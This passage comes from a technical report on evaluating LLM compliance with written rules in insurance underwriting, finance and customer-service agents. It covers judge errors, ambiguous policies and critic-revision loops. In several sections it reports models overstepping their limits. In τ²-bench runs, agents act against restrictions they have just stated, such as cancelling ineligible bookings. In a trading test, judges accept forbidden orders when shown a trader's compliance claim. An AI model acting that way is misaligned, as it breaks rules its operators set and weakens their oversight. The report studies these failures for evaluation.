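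Judges also overlook evidence. In healthcare dialogues, GPT-5 missed 31 violations this way, such as when the agent never requested a document the guideline required. In one insurance call, GPT-5 wrongly flagged the agent for not asking whether the customer preferred email or text message, although the customer had asked the agent to email the documents.

When GPT-5 compared the evidence with the rule, it tended to be too strict on compliant turns and too lenient on violating ones. For example, one rule required the agent to read back "the exact timeframe" of a request. The customer had said "this year's policy term", and the agent repeated those words. GPT-5 flagged the turn because the agent hadn't given calendar dates, although the customer hadn't given any either.

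Yang and colleagues illustrate leniency with the case of a passenger whose wheelchair was damaged. The rule required the agent to transfer the caller "to a human agent or claims workflow". The agent took the claim details itself, and GPT-5 classified this as a claims workflow. The benchmark counts the turn as a violation because no transfer took place. A careful reviewer might reach the same verdict as GPT-5, since the rule doesn't specify whether an automated process can be the claims workflow. At least one of the 41 errors of this kind is therefore debatable.

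A judge that correctly detects a violation may still name the wrong rule. Violation detection accuracy counts the detection as correct anyway. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, the three models did not always agree on which policy an agent had broken. Identifying the right rule matters because a breach of the bank's own cap requires a different response from a breach of the law.

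Code can catch some errors in the judge's own output. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which studies how models sort alerts about possible money laundering, counts three kinds of error in the models' explanations. A model may cite a policy that doesn't exist, get an amount or threshold wrong, or state a fact that appears in none of the cited evidence. If every rule has an identifier, a program can check whether the rule a judge cites exists, and often whether a quoted figure appears in the file.

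### Newer tests on financial rules

General-purpose models had more trouble with the Chinese financial regulations in Dou and colleagues' benchmark. GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 64.1 at judging whether an assistant's reply broke the rules. An 8-billion-parameter model that the team trained for the task scored 85.4, up from 22.9 before training. As in the customer-service benchmark, the training and test examples came from the same process, although experts relabelled the test set. Some of the violations also involve subjects that underwriting manuals don't usually cover, such as illegal fundraising.

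Among recent tests, an experiment by Luo and colleagues from late September 2026 comes closest to judging a recommendation. They took 256 orders that an earlier model had placed in a simulated market. A rule program had rejected 128 of them for breaking a limit and accepted the other 128. Four current models then judged each order from the rules, the state of the account and the proposed trade, without seeing the program's code. An underwriting judge would similarly see the manual, the file and the recommendation. The table shows the percentage of rejected orders that each model wrongly accepted.

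| What the judge saw | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, account and order | 11.9 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 17.5 |
| The same, plus the trader's explanation | 14.8 | 14.8 | 17.6 | 18.3 |
| The same, plus an instruction to check explicitly | 12.9 | 1.6 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| The trader's explanation and the program's decision | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 14.2 |

The judges hardly ever rejected a valid order. They mostly erred by accepting invalid ones, whereas the flight-booking judge mostly raised false alarms. A firm therefore has to measure both kinds of error on its own cases, because it can't assume that a judge will make compliance look better, or worse, than it is.

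All the wrong acceptances concerned limits on cash, holdings or leverage, where the judge had to combine the size of the order with figures from the account. None involved the daily price limit or the ban on selling shares bought the same day. A program is better suited to these account calculations. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could see that the program had rejected an order, it still accepted the order 14.2% of the time, so a firm that combines the two detectors shouldn't let the judge overrule the program on arithmetic.

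Claude Fable accepted eight of the 128 orders it should have rejected when it saw only the facts, and 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation, which included a statement about compliance. Telling the model to explicitly check the order cut the number to two, without causing it to reject any valid orders. For the other three models, the effects of the explanation and the instruction were too small to distinguish from chance.

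These results suggest withholding the recommending model's reasons from a judge that is checking whether the facts satisfy a limit. For some rules, however, the judge needs those reasons. For the loan at 82%, it can tell from the amount and the appraisal alone that the loan exceeds the cap, but it has to read the recommendation to see whether the model named and justified an exception.

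## Edge-case interpretation errors and clear rule violations

After a detector finds a compliance error, the firm must decide what to fix. If the model broke a rule that everyone reads the same way, the fault is in the model or the software around it. If the rule can reasonably be read in two ways and the model chose the reading the firm doesn't want, the firm may need to clarify the rule.

A model can make both edge-case interpretation errors and clear rule violations when applying the 5,000-square-foot limit on groceries from Richardson and colleagues' guidebook. If an application gives the grocery area as 6,000 square feet and the model recommends accepting it, that is a clear violation that no competent underwriter would defend.

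Suppose another shop has 4,800 square feet of shelves and tills, with a 400-square-foot cold store behind them. The shop is within the limit unless the cold store counts, which would bring the total to 5,200 and mean the insurer should decline. One underwriter might include the cold store because refrigeration adds to the fire risk, while another might leave it out because customers never go in. If the guidebook doesn't define grocery area, both interpretations are reasonable.

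### A settled core and an uncertain edge

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules always have some uncertain edge, because the people who write them can't foresee every case. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is doubtful whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart called the plain cases the core of a rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In the doubtful cases, whoever applies the rule has to make a choice that the words alone don't settle.

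A recommendation is a clear violation when it breaks a rule and qualified reviewers agree on what the rule means and how it applies to the facts. An edge-case interpretation error occurs when reviewers could reasonably disagree about the rule's meaning or application, and the model's interpretation differs from the one the firm settles on.

An interpretation error therefore exists only once the firm has settled on a reading. Until the insurer decides whether cold stores count, a tester should record the shop as unresolved and leave it out of the error total. But if the manual requires underwriters to refer doubtful cases, a model that accepts the shop has committed a clear violation, whatever the insurer later decides.

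Sometimes the reference answer is wrong under every reading of the rule. The tester should then correct the reference answer, since the error is in neither the model's recommendation nor the rule.

### When a test scores ambiguity as error

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, searched for unclear rules in τ²-bench, a test in which AI agents handle customer-service requests under a written policy. One airline rule forbids changes to basic economy flights, but another lets all passengers, including those in basic economy, change cabin. The policy doesn't specify whether a passenger can upgrade to economy and then change the flight. In one task, GPT-5 and Mistral Large 3 treated the flight change as allowed after an upgrade, while Kimi K2 Thinking concluded that it was still banned. The test's reference answers were also inconsistent, since one task required the agent to upgrade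 the passenger and then change the flight, while another required it to refuse the change.

Cao found 17 gaps of this kind in the airline and retail policies, and seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on one. The three models succeeded in 37% of their runs on those seven tasks and in 51% on the others. GPT-5, the strongest model, had the largest drop, from 64.5% to 32.1%. Removing the seven tasks widened its lead over Kimi from 12.5 percentage points to 16.2, so a firm comparing the two on all 50 tasks would have underestimated the difference. These figures are rough because each model made only 28 runs on the seven tasks.

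In one of those runs, GPT-5 dealt with a customer complaining about a delayed flight. The policy let the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 took this to mean the customer had to change the booking to qualify. It changed the flights and then issued a certificate for the expected $150. The run scored zero because the reference answer left the booking unchanged.

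τ³-bench, a later version of the test, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified, but left the policy unchanged. Its maintainers had one simulated customer ask for the two-step route and another refuse any upgrade. This gave those two tasks definite answers but left the question about upgrades open for other customers. Cao instead proposes adding one sentence to the policy, telling agents not to suggest an upgrade as a route to a forbidden change unless the customer asks for it. Similarly, an insurer that corrected the answer for a single shop would still have no clear rule for its underwriters and model to apply to the next cold store.

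Software can also settle which reading of a rule applies without anyone changing the text. The retail policy had two of the 17 gaps, but neither affected a task. One rule allowed an agent to use a tool "once per order" without specifying whether a failed attempt counted. The tool blocked a second attempt, so no agent could act on the other reading. A hard gate in an underwriting system would have the same effect, although the programmer may have chosen the reading without asking the policy's owners.

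### Four ways to tell them apart

The tester gives at least two qualified reviewers the rule and the file, without the model's recommendation, and asks each what the rule requires. The reviewers should agree about the 6,000-square-foot shop but may well disagree about the cold store.

Annotators often disagree when the question is broad. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which also used τ²-bench, human annotators agreed on policy compliance only 65% to 74% of the time. Their labels converged only after the study narrowed the question to outcomes. Every automated evaluator scored lower on compliance than a program that always answered "compliant" would have.

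Reviewers can disagree about a clear rule because one of them missed a fact, such as the cold store on the floor plan, so each should cite the words and facts they relied on. Agreement can also be misleading. If every underwriter at the firm learned from the same manager to leave out cold stores, they will all read a vague rule the same way, and the model will appear to have broken a clear one. A reviewer from outside the team is more likely to notice that the rule is vague.

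Models can replace the reviewers when a firm has too many rules for its experts to check. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used three models to judge 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. Fleiss' kappa for the three judges was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

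In one loan underwriting case, Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about a response to a user who had asked for a bank's risk-assessment algorithm. The response offered a simplified example for educational purposes. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it complied, but o3 marked it as a violation because it gave financial advice without a disclaimer. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and attributed most of them to different readings of the specification and few to oversight. They had designed the scenarios to bring principles into conflict, so agreement on routine cases would probably be higher.

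He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method rule by rule. They adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models and asked five open models whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Some of these rules, such as one requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", are far vaguer than anything in a lending policy, so the proportion doesn't apply to banks. An insurer could still rank the clauses of its manual by how often the models disagree and have its experts start with the most disputed.

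*Can someone apply the rule from its words and the file alone?* This check needs no model output, so a firm can run it before testing begins. Cao puts four questions to each clause:

- Does it cover this situation at all?
- Does it settle the boundary cases?
- Is it clear how it combines with other clauses?
- Does it rely on something it leaves unstated?

The grocery rule fails in boundary cases, and the airline's rules on cabins and flights fail when combined. Voboril reports that one of the two "manual review required" verdicts in the Erste Bank prototype arose from a rule with unclear requirements for capital and cash flow.

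A rule can fail this check even though the firm has already settled its meaning, perhaps in a memo defining "grocery area" that nobody gave to the tester. The model's error would then be a clear violation, and if the model never received the memo either, the fix is to supply it. A rule can also seem clear on its own but contradict another rule. Zhang and colleagues treat such contradictions separately from ambiguous wording because no response can satisfy both principles, however carefully the model reads them. The firm then has to state which rule takes priority.

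The tester adds a clarifying sentence, such as "Grocery area includes cold stores and stockrooms", and runs the case again. If the model now declines the shop, the old wording probably caused the error.

The new sentence may instead have worked because it draws attention to the limit, which would help a model that had overlooked the rule altogether. To tell these explanations apart, the tester can run a version that quotes the original rule prominently without clarifying it. If the error disappears with the quotation alone, the model had overlooked the rule, but if it persists until the clarification is added, the wording was probably the cause.

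*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested clarification on a larger scale. In this benchmark, AI agents handle product returns under Amazon's real policy, which accepts items in "original or unused condition" without defining the phrase. Adding text that resolved each ambiguity raised the average policy-adherence score by 0.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. The gain is modest and the scores are noisy, since human annotators who scored the same conversations gave identical marks only 23% of the time. Imposing a fixed rule on the agent's decision worked less well than clarifying the policy.

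Rewording can also change what a rule requires. He et al. had a model rewrite five rules and measured how much twelve ways of interpreting each rule disagreed, on a scale where 0 is complete agreement and 1 is an even split. Scores were between 0.27 and 0.41 before the rewrite and below 0.10 after it. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, while its replacement only forbade promoting or condoning it. Most ordinary answers satisfy the replacement because they don't mention torture, so some of the increase in agreement may have come from making the rule less demanding. However, most of the seven people who compared the two versions did not see a substantial change in meaning.

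An insurer could make the same mistake by limiting "floor space open to customers" to 5,000 square feet. That would settle the argument about cold stores, but it would also admit shops with very large stockrooms, which the insurer may not want to cover.

*Does the model's answer vary over repeated runs?* A model that accepts the cold-store shop in five runs out of ten may be switching between readings of the rule. Cao found more variation on tasks with unclear rules. The variance of four pass-or-fail results, which is 0 when all four match and 0.25 when they split evenly, averaged 0.110 on those tasks and 0.068 on the others.

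The results in *DRIP-R* were much less stable. When Borkakoty and colleagues ran each of four models three times on 98 ambiguous returns, two runs of the same model reached the same outcome between 29% and 70% of the time, depending on the model. All four models chose the same outcome in only 4.2% of the full set of 400 cases. But the simulated customer also varied from run to run, and the study has no matching figures for clear cases, so it is unclear how much of this instability comes from the policy.

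This is the easiest of the four checks to run but the weakest, because models also vary on clear rules, as the 0.068 shows, and can stick to one reading of an unclear rule. In another of Cao's tasks about delayed flights, GPT-5 refused the certificate in all four runs because it always read the clause strictly. Kimi also failed all four, but only because its runs broke down before it reached the question, so consistent failure can also come from a technical fault.

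### Finding the cause

These checks mostly examine the rule, but to repair the system, a tester also needs to know where the model went wrong. The table lists six possible causes of the error for each shop, assuming that the model accepted both shops and that the insurer has since decided that cold stores count.

| Cause | 6,000 square feet, plainly stated | 4,800 plus a 400-square-foot cold store |
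|---|---|---|
| Rule not found | Never retrieves the 5,000 limit | Never retrieves the 5,000 limit |
| Fact missed | Overlooks the floor area | Sees the 4,800 but overlooks the cold store |
| Quantity miscalculated | Compares 6,000 with 5,000 incorrectly | Adds 4,800 and 400 incorrectly |
| Wording misread | Treats the limit as optional advice | Decides that cold stores don't count |
| Missing fact guessed | Doesn't arise, because the area is stated | If the file omits the cold store's size, assumes it is under 200 square feet |
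| Rule understood but not followed | Writes that the shop is too large, then accepts it | Writes that the total is 5,200 and over the limit, then accepts it |

Every entry in the middle column is a clear violation. In the right-hand column, the only interpretation error is the decision that cold stores don't count as grocery area. A model that overlooked the cold store did not interpret the rule, so a clearer definition of grocery area would not have helped. The tester should therefore record the cause of an error separately from whether the rule was clear.

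Cao's study does not separate interpretation errors from clear violations. It classifies whole tasks, so every failure on a task with an unclear rule lowers the score for unclear rules. Mistral failed three of its four runs on one of the two upgrade tasks, yet it never raised the possibility of an upgrade. In each failed run it stated a restriction correctly and then acted against it, for example by cancelling a booking it had just found ineligible for cancellation. These failures look like clear violations that happened to occur in a task with an unclear rule. Kimi's broken runs also count against the unclear-rule tasks. Part of the gap between 37% and 51% is therefore not due to ambiguity.

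One way to find the cause is to give the model a little more help each time and see when its recommendation changes. For the 6,000-square-foot shop, the tester would:

1. Add the text of the 5,000 limit to the prompt. If the model now declines, it hadn't found the rule.
2. Point out the floor area as well. If this makes the difference, the model had missed the fact.
3. State that 6,000 is more than 5,000. If the model changes its answer only now, it had made the comparison incorrectly.
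4. State that the limit is mandatory. If that works, it had misread the rule.

If a model still accepts the shop after being given the rule, the fact, the comparison and the meaning, it isn't acting on them. A hard gate is the obvious remedy. Each step needs several runs, because a model whose answers vary at random could appear to respond to whichever hint came last.

Cases with missing facts need a different check. The tester adds the cold store's size to the file, trying one small figure and one large one. If the model declines the shop at 400 square feet and accepts it at 100, it can apply the rule. Its mistake was accepting the shop when the size was missing, and it needs an instruction to refer such cases. The Erste prototype probably made this kind of mistake with the covenants it couldn't match to a loan.

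### How much harm a slip does

Whether a rule was clear reveals little about the damage from breaking it. The examples below are invented.

| | Minor | Serious |
|---|---|---|
| Clear violation | Accepts a shop of 5,010 square feet | Accepts a fireworks factory that the manual excludes |
| Interpretation error | Leaves out the cold store of one small shop | Decides that a $20 million warehouse across the road from a river is not "on the waterfront" |

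A single recommendation can contain both an edge-case interpretation error and a clear rule violation. Mistral twice read the rule on certificates for delayed flights leniently and paid customers who hadn't changed their bookings. One payment was $50, which matched the reference answer. The other was $200, because Mistral used the rate for cancelled flights and counted the passengers on the wrong reservation. The $200 was wrong under either reading of the rule, although the decision to pay was debatable.

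To grade an error's severity, a reviewer can ask how much money is at stake, whether the recommendation breaks the law or only the firm's own rules, whether anyone can reverse it before it takes effect, and how many cases are affected. Leaving out one cold store is trivial, but a model that applies the same reading to 500 shops could move an insurer's whole book away from its risk appetite. Reviewers should grade severity before they learn whether the customer later made a claim, because a bad decision can turn out well by luck.

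Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders, requires them to grade the defects found in their own quality reviews by severity, with the highest grade for defects that make a loan ineligible for sale to it. Lenders can use these grades to see which loans need attention first, but not whether an underwriter ignored a rule or misread an unclear one. A firm testing a model needs to know both how severe an error is and whether the model broke a clear rule or misread an unclear one.

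American bank supervisors' treatment of policy exceptions adds another distinction. A bank needs to interpret a rule when its meaning is unclear, but should use an exception when the rule is clear and suits the case badly. The 80% cap is clear, so approving the loan at 82% requires an exception. A model that approves the loan without mentioning the cap clearly violates the rule, and calling this an edge case would excuse the missing exception record.

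### Can "edge case" excuse any failure?

The people who build a system often classify its errors, and they have an interest in attributing them to ambiguity in the manual. Roy and Singh, for instance, describe the errors that remained after their second pass as edge cases. Someone with a reason to find ambiguity can find it in almost any rule. A vendor whose model accepted the 6,000-square-foot shop could ask whether "grocery" includes the aisle that sells cleaning products.

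Separating edge-case errors from clear violations is still worthwhile, because otherwise a firm would keep adjusting its model to fit a rule its own underwriters can't agree on. But the classification must be hard for an interested party to manipulate. Reviewers should classify each pairing of a rule with a set of facts before they know whether any system erred, or which one. The tester can mix the failed cases with ones the model got right to keep reviewers from guessing.

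The firm should also publish the rule it used to sort the cases, so that outsiders can apply it. Cao does this for several of the airline gaps. For the delayed-flight clause, a task counts as affected if the reference answer issues a certificate without a completed change or cancellation. Cao excludes failures caused by the simulated customer or by a clear procedural error. Cao identified all 17 gaps by reading the policies before looking at any agent's behaviour, which guards against inventing an ambiguity to explain a failure. However, the exclusions don't seem to have removed Mistral's contradictory runs, and Cao gives no figure for agreement with a second classifier. The changes in τ³-bench offer some outside support. If its maintainers had chosen their 29 tasks at random, the chance of including all seven of Cao's would have been only 1.6%.

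Reviewer agreement needs careful reporting because most slips are likely to be clear, and two reviewers who usually answer "clear" will often match by chance. Suppose they classify 100 slips. Both call 75 of them clear and 10 of them edge cases, and they split on the other 15, with one reviewer calling seven of these clear and the other calling eight clear. They agree on 85%, which sounds high. Cohen's kappa, the two-reviewer counterpart of the measure that Zhang and colleagues used, corrects for chance:

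kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

One reviewer answered "clear" 82 times and the other 83 times, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 71% of the slips. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, which is only moderate agreement. The 15 disputed slips could fall on either side, so the firm should report a range of 75 to 90 clear violations. Planted violations that are meant to be clear, like those of Yang and colleagues, help check the reviewers. A reviewer who calls many of them edge cases is being too generous.

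A case should count as an edge case only until the firm decides how to interpret the rule. When the insurer decides that cold stores count, it should add the dated decision to the manual and give the new text to both the underwriters and the model. If the model then leaves out a cold store, that is a clear violation. If the same question appears among the edge cases month after month, whoever was supposed to settle it is at fault.

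## Testing a critic that checks the draft against the rules

A firm can try to catch mistakes before a recommendation reaches a human by adding a critic, a model pass that reviews the draft so the model can revise it. The most direct evidence on whether this improves compliance comes from Roy and Singh, who ran 500 underwriting cases with and without a critic.

### One critique and one revision

In this system, the model first drafts a recommendation and explains its reasoning. The critic gets the draft, the reasoning and the relevant passages of the manual. It is prompted to act as a sceptical internal reviewer, check every stated fact against the submission, look for guideline violations and unsupported assumptions, and test the decision against at least one hypothetical scenario. It returns a numbered list of issues, each with a severity, and a verdict of "approved" or "requires revision".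 The model then revises the draft once, and a human underwriter makes the decision.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the draft and, with a different prompt, checks it as the critic. The critic was the second pass that pointed out the old wiring in the 1970 apartment building. In the restaurant case, without the critic, the model missed the bar on the menu and recommended cover at standard restaurant rates. The critic flagged the contradiction, and the revised draft recommended cover only after confirming whether the restaurant served alcohol, with liquor liability cover if it did.

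In both cases, the first pass overlooked evidence that was already in the file. The restaurant case is also hard to score. If the manual requires a referral when a decisive fact is missing, the tester has to decide whether "bind, subject to clarification" meets that requirement.

A critic that sees the draft's reasoning may approve more violations. In Luo and colleagues' simulated trading test, Claude Fable accepted more forbidden orders when it could read the trader's explanation.

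### What to count

Three measures describe how well the loop works:

catch rate = genuine issues the critic flags ÷ all genuine issues in the drafts

false-flag share = flags that reviewers reject ÷ all flags

correction rate = flagged genuine issues that the revision fixes ÷ all flagged genuine issues

To calculate the catch rate, reviewers have to search the drafts for issues themselves. If they check only the critic's flags, they leave out the issues it missed, and the catch rate comes out at 100%. The false-flag share is different from the false-positive rate. Roy and Singh call their 12% a false-positive rate, but they explain it as about one flag in eight, which makes it a false-flag share.

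Catching mistakes and correcting them are separate abilities. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reported an early finding that models failed to locate mistakes in reasoning but could fix them once someone pointed them out. If a critic catches 90% of mistakes and the revision fixes half of those, 55% remain. The same share remains if the critic catches half and the revision fixes 90% of those. The first system needs a better revision step, and the second needs a better critic.

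A revision can also break a rule that the draft had followed, so a tester should compare each draft with its revision:

| | Revision follows the rules | Revision breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft followed the rules** | No change | New slip |
| **Draft broke a rule** | Corrected slip | Remaining slip |

The totals before and after give only the number of corrected slips minus the number of new ones.

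### Results on 500 cases

| Measure | Model alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with the guidelines | 95% | 98.5% |
| Matches the experts' decision | 92% | 96% |
| Matches on 100 simple cases | 98% | 99% |
| Matches on 250 medium cases | 93% | 97% |
| Matches on 150 complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Misses a key risk factor | 35% | 12% |
| Contains an unsupported statement | 11.3% | 3.8% |

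The critic helped most on complex cases and made almost no difference on simple ones. The number of risky applications the system would have wrongly approved for insurance fell from 18 to 5. The median processing time rose from 15 to 20 minutes, and the estimated cost of running the model rose from $0.29 to $0.55 per case. The extra time and money are worth spending if the critic prevents even a few bad policies.

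The critic made a larger difference in smaller stress tests. Roy and Singh planted contradictions in 30 files, and the model detected them in 13 files without the critic and 27 with it. On 20 cases from unfamiliar types of insurance, the model deferred to a human four times without the critic and all 20 times with it. This matters for compliance because models often decide cases that they should refer to a human.

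The critic flagged 45% of the 500 cases, with an average of 2.3 flags in each flagged case. It caught 87% of genuine issues, 12% of its flags were false, and 91% of the corrections succeeded. These rates work out to about 520 flags, of which about 455 were genuine. If each genuine flag concerned a different issue, the drafts contained about 525 genuine issues. Only about 25 of the 500 recommendations broke a guideline, so the catch rate mostly reflects other problems, such as unsupported statements and missing risk factors. Roy and Singh give no separate catch rate for broken guidelines.

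They also don't report how many right decisions became wrong, but their statistics allow a rough estimate. The gain of four percentage points is a net gain of about 20 cases. They used McNemar's test, which compares the number of cases that improved with the number that got worse. Its p-value is the probability of a split at least that uneven if the critic made no difference. With 20 decisions corrected and none spoiled, the p-value would be about 0.000002. The reported value is 0.003, which would fit about 30 corrected and 10 spoiled. This estimate relies on rounded figures, and some of the spoiled decisions may be due to random variation between runs rather than bad advice from the critic.

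### From 25 slips to eight

If the critic's general rates held for rule slips, the 25 slips should have fallen to about five:

25 × (1 − 0.87 × 0.91) ≈ 5

Roy and Singh report a fall of 68%, which leaves eight cases. The estimate of five is a calculation, not a published result. With so few cases, chance alone could explain the difference, though there are other possible explanations.

Only 78% of the critic's flags led to a revision. Since 12% of the flags were false, at least 10% of them, or about 50, were genuine but changed nothing. The 91% may therefore be the success rate among the flags that did lead to a revision. If the model wisely ignored every false flag, it acted on about 89% of the genuine ones:

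25 × (1 − 0.87 × 0.89 × 0.91) ≈ 7.4

If the revision left genuine and false flags unresolved equally often, the estimate rises to 9.6, so the reported eight lies between the two estimates. On the lower estimate, the critic missed about three of the remaining slips and flagged about four that the revision didn't fix. A firm could catch these four with little effort by showing the underwriter every unresolved flag.

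Rule slips may also be harder to notice than other issues. If the correction rate was 91% and every genuine flag led to a revision, catching about 75% of rule slips would leave eight uncorrected.

Some of the eight remaining slips may be new ones that the revision introduced. If the critic had corrected 17 slips and caused none, the p-value for compliance would be about 0.00002, far below the reported 0.008. Even if all eight remaining slips were new, it would be about 0.005, so the published figures are not quite consistent. A table of corrected, remaining and new slips would resolve this.

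### Were the remaining slips minor?

Roy and Singh describe the errors that remained after the critic's check as minor and say human reviewers easily spotted and corrected them. They attribute these errors mostly to "edge-case interpretations". They don't publish the rule they used to classify the errors, the number in each class or how often the classifiers agreed.

Their list of failures gives some reason for doubt. One category, "missed edge case", covers any case where the system missed a subtle risk or a guideline condition. It accounts for about 2% of cases, or ten. That is more than the eight compliance slips, so the two counts must measure different things. Their example is a property with a daycare on the premises. Neither the first pass nor the critic fully recognised that the daycare triggered a special underwriting rule.

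If the file mentioned the daycare and the rule covered daycares, no competent underwriter would dispute what the rule required, so the recommendation was a clear violation caused by a rule or fact the model overlooked. It would be an edge case only if the wording were unclear, for instance about whether an informal playroom for employees' children counts as a daycare. For this category, Roy and Singh suggest expanding the knowledge base and adding checklists. That would help a model that overlooks rules, but it wouldn't settle what an unclear rule means.

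Calling an error "minor" also requires evidence. An error that is easy to spot can still be serious if a busy reviewer misses it, and the insurer presumably had a reason for writing a special rule for daycares.

### Where the cases came from

Roy and Singh took their 500 cases from a Snorkel AI dataset of about 1,000 underwriting conversations. They say the reference answers are decisions that experienced underwriters reached by consensus, with a senior reviewer settling disagreements.

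Snorkel AI's own descriptions are hard to match with this. The company describes conversations like those in its UNDERWRITE benchmark, in which a junior underwriter at an invented insurer asks an AI assistant for help with tasks such as checking an applicant against the insurer's appetite or setting policy limits and deductibles. According to *SnorkelUnderwrite*, the benchmark's web page, a program generates the reference answers from the task data. Neither description mentions complete files with inspection reports and menus, or decisions to bind, decline or refer.

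Roy and Singh may have built such files from the conversations and asked underwriters to decide them, but they don't say they did. They also attribute the guideline excerpts they withheld to "the deploying insurer", although the insurer in Snorkel's dataset is fictional. It is therefore unclear which cases and rules were used to calculate the 95% and 98.5%.

The choice of tasks could also greatly affect the results. In Snorkel's tests from July 2025, average accuracy across models was 78% on deductibles, 62% on appetite checks and 38% on product recommendations.

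Even if the cases are sound, the study covers one model, one insurer's guidelines and curated files. Real submissions are messier, and another insurer's rules might be harder to check.

### Would any second pass have helped as much?

The critic nearly doubled the cost of running the model, so a fair test would compare it with a simpler method that costs the same. The tester could ask the model to check its own draft, or have it write two independent drafts and refer the case when they disagree. Roy and Singh compared the critic only with a single pass, so their study doesn't show whether the critic's role and instructions mattered or whether any extra computation would have done as much.

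In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models of the time could not improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. They recommended this kind of comparison, between self-correction and other methods that use several answers, such as self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several attempts. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which Roy and Singh cite, also concluded that models rarely correct their own mistakes without reliable feedback.

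Later results are more favourable. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that models improved their answers without outside feedback, most consistently on tasks where an answer is easy to verify. Stronger models sometimes gained little, and weaker ones sometimes couldn't revise well. In one result from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), revision raised Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy from 74% to 78.3% on questions about telling causes from correlations. A critic could plausibly help check whether a loan exceeds a stated cap, since that is easy to verify. By the same reasoning, it should help less with judging whether a borrower's cash flow is "adequate".

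A stronger model may gain less from a critic partly because it already checks its work while answering. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, mostly in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An extra round of checking added almost nothing for models like Qwen3. A firm that measured a critic's benefit with one model should therefore measure it again after upgrading the model.

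Testers also need to make sure the critic can affect the result. *GANDR* (2026) describes a legal question-answering system that released its first draft whenever the draft passed a format and procedure check, regardless of the critic's verdict. This happened in about 98% of runs. Comparing the system with and without its critic would have measured little more than random variation, so the developers did not attribute any difference to the critic.

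Roy and Singh's critic had more opportunity to change the results, because it flagged 45% of cases. It asked for no changes in the other 55%, so any difference between the two set-ups in those cases must come from chance or from another part of the process. Scoring the first draft and the revision from the same run would remove this noise, because the revision would be compared with the draft it started from.

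### Critics that use a different model

A model that overlooked a rule while writing the draft may overlook it again as the critic. A different model might have different blind spots. Lu and colleagues found that models were more useful for checking answers from other model families than for checking their own. When stronger models checked their own answers or those of close relatives, they accepted wrong ones more often. The study measured this with verifier gain:

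verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a model gets 80% of answers right and 90% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is ten percentage points. A checker that accepts everything has a gain of zero. The measure assumes that the system keeps producing new answers until the checker accepts one, but an underwriting critic asks for only one revision, so the sizes of the gains don't apply to it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On seven sets of reasoning problems, agreement among different models identified correct answers better than a single model judging its own answers.

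*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of Korean-language code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A single review by GPT-5.4 did not score significantly better than one by Claude in a fresh session. But one review from each model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models. Many of the records for the Claude reviews also lack the original output, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

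Song also found that asking Claude to review its work in the same conversation gave significantly worse results than starting a fresh session. On average, each review method still missed most of the planted errors. These errors included missing functions, factual mistakes and internal contradictions, so the catch rates are weak evidence of how often a critic would notice a breach of a written guideline.

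*No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on written policies. The test uses the airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, the customer-service test that Cao examined for unclear rules. The system keeps a running record of what the customer wants and which conditions apply. Before the agent changes anything, such as an order or a booking, a reviewer checks the proposed action against the policy, the conversation and the record, and then passes it, sends it back for revision or blocks it.

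The table shows the average task success rate across four Qwen3 models. The averages for self-reflection and the two reviewers are calculated from each model's results.

| Set-up | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Model reflects on its own work | 38.9% | 39.3% |
| Running record, no reviewer | 50.0% | 39.3% |
| Running record, same model as reviewer | 48.8% | 39.8% |
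| Running record, GPT-5.1 as reviewer | 53.4% | 43.7% |

Self-reflection helped on the airline tasks and hurt on the retail ones. Once the system had a running record, adding the same model as a reviewer made little difference to the success rate, while using GPT-5.1 as the reviewer raised it by 3.4 points in retail and 4.4 in airline. The same-model reviewer did help with accuracy on the airline tasks, where 88% of the agents' changes were correct, compared with 82% for the model alone and about 92% with GPT-5.1 as the reviewer.

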